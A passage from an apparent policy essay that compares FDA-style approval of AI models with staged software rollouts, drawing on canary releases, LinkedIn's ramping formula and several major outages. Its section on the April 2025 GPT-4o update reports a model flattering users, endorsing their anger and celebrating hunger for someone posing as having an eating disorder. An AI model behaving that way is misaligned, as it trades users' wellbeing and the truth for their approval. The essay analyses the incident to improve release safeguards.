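Opponents point to the harm caused by delay. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay published after Hassett's remarks, gives the example of propranolol, a heart drug that the FDA approved in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe. The agency didn't approve it for high blood pressure until 1978. According to the essay, experts estimate that this and related delays led to thousands of deaths a year. Regulators get blamed when a drug kills people but seldom when one arrives too late, so they tend to be too cautious. The essay adds that approval would favour large companies, which can afford it, and might violate the constitutional protection of speech.

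The argument about incentives is strong, and clozapine's 36 years of restrictions support it. The essay's comparison of timescales is weaker. It says that drugs take 10 to 15 years to develop, while AI models are often released and replaced in 10 to 15 months. But research and trials take up most of a drug's development time, and the FDA's decision usually takes about a year. The harm from delaying an AI model also depends on what people can use in the meantime. A patient waiting for the first effective treatment has no alternative, while a customer waiting for Fable 5.2 could use Fable 5.1. Delay would do much more harm if the new model could find cures or repair software that earlier models couldn't, though early access for selected users would prevent part of that harm. The essay accepts that cybersecurity defenders should get powerful tools first.

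Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, also opposes FDA-style approval, but thinks the government's handling of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 was in some ways worse. An established approval process has technical criteria, published reasons and a right of appeal, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate in private over an order whose basis it couldn't examine. A formal process can therefore leave a company freer than an informal one, because the company knows what it has to prove. Londoño wants Congress to write clear limits into law.

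Some senators have since moved towards giving the federal government formal power to block unsafe models. Stan (2026) reported in September, in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, that negotiators wanted this power alongside a duty of care for AI companies. The draft would also override state AI laws.

The power to say no would be the easiest part of drug approval to copy. The FDA uses it at the end of a long process. It reviews the company's plan for each trial before the trial begins, so both sides know roughly what result will count. AI has few agreed tests of that kind. *Certified Safe* (2024) favours serious consideration of approval for frontier AI, but accepts that governments need to do a good deal of preparatory work before it could be effective. Until then, an official deciding whether to block a model would have much the same incomplete evidence as the company,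 and would need some of the same graded options. The FDA has found such options much harder to add once a product is on sale, which suggests writing them into the first decision, with an expiry date for each.

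## What gradual software rollout shows

Software companies can reverse a release decision much faster than drug regulators can. A company that runs a website can send a new version to 1% of its visitors and withdraw it five minutes later. Large internet companies routinely make these "canary releases". A hosted AI model is also software on a company's servers, so its developer could use the same method, though how well it would work depends on what goes wrong.

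### How engineers run a canary

Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of its published guidance on running reliable services, describes how to release software gradually. Engineers run the new version on a small part of the service, called the canary, and keep the old version on the rest, called the control. They choose a few measures, such as failed requests, and decide how far the canary may differ from the control. Then they send real traffic to both, wait, and compare the results. They widen the release if the results are similar, and pause it or roll it back, often automatically, if the canary is clearly worse.

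The old and new versions run at the same time because traffic changes from hour to hour. An engineer who compared the new version on Monday with the old one on Sunday might mistake the change in traffic at the start of the working week for a fault in the new version.

If a new version fails 20% of requests but gets only 5% of the traffic, the error rate for the whole service is only 1%. Limiting the traffic spares most users, but it can also hide the fault, since a service may have a 1% error rate for many other reasons. Engineers therefore track the new and old versions separately, which makes it easy to see that the new one fails 20% of requests and the old one almost none.

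Smaller faults take more traffic to detect. If the old version's error rate is p₁ and the new one's is p₂, each group needs roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

requests. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, n is about 23,500. A service that handles 1,000 requests a second would send that many to a 5% canary in about eight minutes.

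By then, the new version would have caused about 24 extra failures. A 1% canary would cause the same number, because it needs the same 23,500 requests, although it takes 39 minutes to get them. A smaller canary helps much more when the delay comes from something other than sample size, such as a fault that builds up over hours or an engineer who has to wake up. If the company takes an hour to react, a full release causes 3,600 extra failures and a 5% canary causes 180.

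Google advises engineers to use no more than about a dozen measures. With 100 independent measures, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, a good release would set off at least one alarm 99% of the time. Staff might then ignore the alarms or turn off the canary process.

Google also describes "traffic teeing", in which engineers copy real requests to the new version and throw its responses away. An AI developer could use this to test a new chatbot on real questions without showing anyone its answers. An agent is harder to test this way, because when it handles a copied payment request, it either makes the payment a second time or stops before the step that matters.

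There is little public evidence on how many incidents canaries prevent. *Canary analysis*, by Davidovich and Chamley, gives an estimate from the navigation app Waze that canaries can prevent a quarter of incidents on its services, including most of those that users would notice. This is the company's own estimate. Preventing a quarter of incidents is a large benefit for a precaution that takes little effort, though the other three-quarters would still happen.

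### LinkedIn's rule for widening a release

LinkedIn was running more than 5,000 experiments a year on its website and apps when its engineers wrote a rule for widening them. Staff had used over 300 different sequences of steps in 2015, and they typically spent about six days on each step, whether it covered 5% of users or 50%. Xu, Duan and Huang (2018), in *SQR*, proposed choosing the next step by its risk. SQR stands for speed, quality and risk. In simplified form, the risk is

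R(q) = |δ| × r × q

where q is the share of traffic that would get the new version, r is the share of traffic the change affects, and δ is the relative change in some measure, such as revenue. LinkedIn sets a tolerance for each measure, based on how much damage to the whole company's figure it would accept in a day. Suppose a change affects half of all traffic and lowers a measure by 4%, and the tolerance is 0.5%. The company can then widen the release to 25%, since 0.04 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.005.

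The full formula also sets a minimum for r and q. Without one, a change that was terrible for the users who received it could always pass if few enough users received it.

Nobody knows δ exactly, so the method tests the data again each day and recommends widening the release, waiting or stopping. Xu and colleagues explain that they have to translate risk into "a binary decision of ramping up or not". But the size of the step depends on the evidence, because the method picks the largest of five shares, from 1% to 50%, whose risk looks tolerable. LinkedIn thus makes a series of yes-or-no decisions about a share that can vary.

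The method is deliberately permissive. It allows up to a 20% chance of widening a release whose risk is too high, but only a 1% chance of stopping one whose risk is acceptable. If seven days of data are inconclusive, it recommends widening. Under AI developers' "cannot rule out" rule, by contrast, an unresolved danger is a reason for more safeguards. Both approaches make sense in their own setting, because LinkedIn can quickly find and reverse a bad experiment, while a developer can't take back instructions for a weapon once a model has given them out.

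A comparison of two software versions is most precise when each gets half the traffic. If a share q of traffic gets the new version, the variance of the measured difference is proportional to 1/[q(1 − q)], which is more than five times as large at 5% as at 50%. Xu and colleagues recommend reaching 50% quickly and staying there for at least a week, so the results include weekends and occasional visitors.

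A slower rollout can do more damage than a faster one. In one example, a change reduces revenue by 1%, which is too little to detect with 10% of traffic. After two weeks at 10%, the company has lost as much as it would in 1.4 days of full release and still hasn't detected the loss. Two days at 50% would have been enough to detect it, at the cost of one day of full release. An AI developer that keeps a model in a small preview for months may similarly prolong a harm that the preview is too small to detect.

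Xu and colleagues replayed 484 past experiments. After one day at 5%, the method recommended widening 58% of them, and a full week of data didn't change any of those recommendations. In the replay, experiments that reached 50% took a median of 12 days, about half the actual time. This is good evidence that the method is consistent and fast, but weaker evidence that its decisions were right, because the week of data that confirmed each decision came from the same experiment and the same measures.

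LinkedIn sometimes keeps about 5% of users on the old version for a month or more after everyone else has moved to the new one. An AI developer could do the same to look for slow effects, such as growing dependence on a chatbot. LinkedIn learned nothing from most of these comparisons, so a developer would need to decide beforehand what to look for.

### Four outages that began with skipped stages

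CrowdStrike, Google and Cloudflare all released their main software gradually, but each sent certain settings or data to every machine at once. Updates sent this way caused four large outages between July 2024 and December 2025.

| Date | What the company sent everywhere | Time to withdraw or disable the fault | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 19, 2024 | CrowdStrike's rules for detecting attacks | 78 minutes | About 10 days for 99% of machines |
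| June 12, 2025 | Google Cloud's policy data | 40 minutes | Up to 2 hours 40 minutes in a large region |
| November 18, 2025 | Cloudflare's file for detecting bots | About 3 hours | Almost 6 hours |
| December 5, 2025 | A Cloudflare setting that turned off a test tool | 25 minutes | 25 minutes |

CrowdStrike's security software runs deep inside Windows, where a fault can crash the whole computer. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the company tried new versions of this software on its own computers and then with early adopters before general release. The company skipped these steps for Rapid Response Content, the frequent updates that describe new kinds of attack. One such update crashed about 8.5 million Windows devices, under 1% of the total by Microsoft's count, and disrupted hospitals and airlines, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*.

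The update format had 21 fields, but the software supplied only 20 values. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that tests and earlier updates had accepted anything in the last field, so the software had never needed to read the missing value. The July update required a specific value there, and computers crashed when the software tried to read it. Four earlier updates of the same type had worked, and CrowdStrike relied partly on that record when it sent the new one to everybody. A canary group of 1,000 machines would almost certainly have revealed the fault. CrowdStrike now sends these updates to a canary group and then to successively wider groups, waiting after each step, and lets customers choose when and where to install them.

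A staged rollout did not expose the fault in the Google code that failed in June 2025. According to Google's incident report, republished in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), the company added a feature on May 29 to its system for checking customers' requests and released it region by region. The faulty part would run only after a certain kind of policy change, and nobody made one until June 12. That change contained blank fields, reached every region within seconds and made the system crash repeatedly around the world.

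Two weeks without problems provided no evidence about the code because it had never run. Google responded by requiring feature flags, which let engineers turn on a new feature for a few users at a time, and by spreading policy data in steps. A preview of an AI model can also fail to reveal a problem if no early user makes the kind of request, or connects the kind of tool, that would trigger it.

Cloudflare runs a network that delivers and protects other companies' websites. In November 2025, its engineers were gradually changing permissions on a database, which caused a file for detecting bots to double in size. Cloudflare (2025) reports that the company rebuilt this file every five minutes and sent it to its whole network, where the software couldn't handle the larger version. Because only part of the database had changed, some copies of the file were good and others were bad, so the network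 kept failing and recovering. Engineers at first suspected an attack. The gradual change made the fault harder to diagnose because nobody was comparing the changed part of the database with the rest.

The December outage began while Cloudflare was protecting customers from a newly discovered flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. According to Cloudflare (2025), engineers released the main change gradually. An internal testing tool didn't support the change, so they turned the tool off through a system that reaches every server within seconds. This triggered a years-old bug, and customers who accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic went offline.

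Cloudflare's engineers had used a killswitch, a control for quickly disabling a faulty rule, on a type of rule it had never been used on before. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025), a reliability engineer's blog post, strongly supports killswitches but notes that every safety feature adds complexity and can create new kinds of failure. An AI developer should therefore rehearse its emergency controls before it needs them.

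Cloudflare had promised staged configuration changes after the November outage but hadn't finished them by December. Cloudflare (2026) announced in May that the work was complete. A new system, Snapstone, releases settings gradually, monitors their effects and can reverse them automatically. If a server can't read a new file, it keeps using the last good one. Cloudflare also now tests changes to one of its main systems on free customers' traffic first. Early access to a software change is mostly a risk, so the company starts with the customers whose complaints would hurt it least. By contrast, large companies and security teams were the first to get new AI models in 2026, when early access was mostly an advantage.

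CrowdStrike and Cloudflare skipped gradual rollout because attackers move quickly, and an AI developer trying to close a jailbreak has the same reason to hurry. But Cloudflare concluded that it rarely needs near-instant changes. A reasonable compromise is to skip gradual rollout only when restoring a combination of software and settings that has already run safely. Cloudflare's December change wouldn't have qualified, even though it only turned something off.

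AI services have outages like these too. On February 27, 2026, a settings change overloaded a safety filter shared by all Gemini models, and customers got errors instead of answers. Google Cloud (2026) reports that automated monitoring alerted engineers after 17 minutes and that the service recovered in just under two hours, after a rollback. AI developers should therefore stage changes to classifiers, instructions and permissions as carefully as they stage new models.

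Google and Cloudflare want many of their checks to "fail open", so that requests still go through if a check breaks. This remedy is sensible for a check on how much of a service a customer has used, but it would be dangerous to copy for AI safeguards. A classifier that blocks help with biological weapons should fail closed, refusing requests when it breaks. If it failed open, a canary might not reveal the problem, because customers would get fewer refusals and no errors.

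### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

The closest AI equivalent of these outages came in April 2025, when an OpenAI update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to please users at the expense of the truth or the users' own interests. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a conversation in which someone pretended to have an eating disorder and ChatGPT wrote affirmations that celebrated hunger. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

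OpenAI had first tried the update on a small number of users. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company measured these users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers they preferred, and how they used the product. They seemed to like the new version. OpenAI's automated tests of behaviour also looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but none specifically identified sycophancy.

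OpenAI then had to decide whether to launch the update when the numbers were favourable but a few people were uneasy about it. It launched because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

A larger trial probably wouldn't have helped, because it would have measured the same preference more precisely. Many people enjoy flattery, so the ratings could improve as the model became more sycophantic. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, and it suspects that this and other changes weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy. The trial therefore tested the model partly on the kind of approval its training had rewarded.

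LinkedIn's formula offers a partial defence, because the sign of δ doesn't affect the result. Xu and colleagues had seen apparent improvements turn out to be bad, so they treat an unexpectedly large rise as a risk too. The formula would have flagged the GPT-4o update only if the ratings had risen a lot, and OpenAI's account doesn't give the figures.

OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it on Friday. By Sunday the model's behavior was clearly a problem. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, compared with the 12 years that Makena stayed on the American market.

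OpenAI withdrew the update quickly, but it had also released it quickly, so complaints had almost no time to slow the rollout. If OpenAI had paused at 1% of users, about five million people a week would still have had the update. That is probably enough for the same complaints to surface, while exposing a hundredth as many users.

OpenAI said it would start testing for sycophancy before releases, sometimes add an early trial for volunteers, and announce even subtle updates. Its most important commitment was to let problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality block a launch, even if user trials look good and the only evidence of a problem is people's judgement. Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's account to a good report on a service outage. OpenAI's decision in 2026 to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra over alignment tests is consistent with this commitment, though by then the company had other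 reasons to be strict.

### When rollback works

A rollback helps only if the previous version was safe. The Decoder, citing a *New York Times* investigation, reports nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The report doesn't establish that the April update caused any of these cases. But in March, OpenAI's chief executive was already getting emails from people who felt ChatGPT understood them as nobody had before, so earlier versions may have had a milder form of the same fault. A canary that only compares a new version with an old one will miss a fault they share. Google therefore recommends also checking both against fixed standards.

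The company also has to be able to reach every copy. CrowdStrike corrected its update within 78 minutes, but that did little for computers already stuck in a restart loop. A hosted model is easier to withdraw, as the suspension of Fable 5 showed. Published weights are harder to withdraw than CrowdStrike's update, because its customers wanted the repair, while people who have downloaded a model may not want to give it up.

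Engineers need working tools to roll back a change, and an outage can disable those tools. During its two outages, Cloudflare's own security systems kept some staff from reaching the controls they needed. Google couldn't post its first public notice for about an hour because its status page had also failed. Cloudflare has since created backup access for 18 important services and held a drill for more than 200 people. An AI developer that uses the same model to serve customers and to monitor their use would lose that monitoring if it had to switch the model off, and should prepare for this.

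Even a perfect rollback only prevents further harm. A visitor who got an error page can reload it, but a person who made a bad decision on a chatbot's advice may be unable to reverse that decision. Google's calculation of how much a canary limits damage covers failed requests, and Google notes in a footnote that it "obviously does not cover" incidents such as a data leak. A faulty version that exposes a customer database can leak more than 5% of the records even if it receives only 5% of the traffic.

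### Which AI failures a canary can catch

A canary release works best for faults that happen often, appear quickly, show up in the developer's measurements and stop when the developer restores the old version. The entries in the table are judgements about how some AI failures fit these conditions, and individual cases will vary.

| Failure | How soon it usually appears | Can the developer measure it? | Does a rollback end the harm? |
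|---|---|---|---|
| Overloaded servers or safety filters | Minutes | Yes, automatically | Yes |
| Classifiers blocking harmless requests | Hours | Yes, if people review a sample | Mostly |
| Agents failing tasks or deleting files | Hours to days | Partly, since some users won't notice | Only if there are backups |
| Flattery and bad personal advice | Days to months | Only with the right tests | Not for people already harmed |
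| Agents breaking into outside systems | Days to months | Only by searching their logs | It stops new break-ins |
| Criminals using a jailbreak in attacks | Whenever they choose | Rarely | No, they keep the code and stolen data |
| Help with making a biological weapon | Possibly years | Almost never in time | No |

A developer could follow LinkedIn's approach almost unchanged for the failures near the top of the table and widen access within days. A limited release can also reveal flattery and careless agents, but this requires better measures and longer waits.

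Serious misuse is harder to detect in a gradual rollout, partly because it is rare. Detecting a rise from one harmful event in a million requests to two in a million takes about 23.5 million requests per group. If the developer notices only one event in ten, it takes about 235 million per group. A popular AI service may handle that many, so traffic volume isn't necessarily the main obstacle.

The larger obstacle is that the people harmed by an AI model often aren't its users. A website's error measurements include the visitors affected by a failure. But if someone uses an AI model to attack a hospital, the hospital is in neither the canary nor the control group, and the attacker's conversation may look like a success and even get a good rating.

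Random selection also doesn't keep attackers out. In a 5% canary with randomly selected accounts, an attacker with 20 accounts has about a 64% chance of getting the new version on at least one of them, so a small canary can't replace vetting users.

Google advises engineers to keep each change small and self-contained so that they can easily test and reverse it. A new AI model, by contrast, can change everything the service does at once. A developer can still separate some of the changes by first widening access to the model's everyday abilities with the strictest classifiers and permissions in place, then relaxing those restrictions in separate steps. If misuse then rises, the developer will have a much better idea of which change to reverse.
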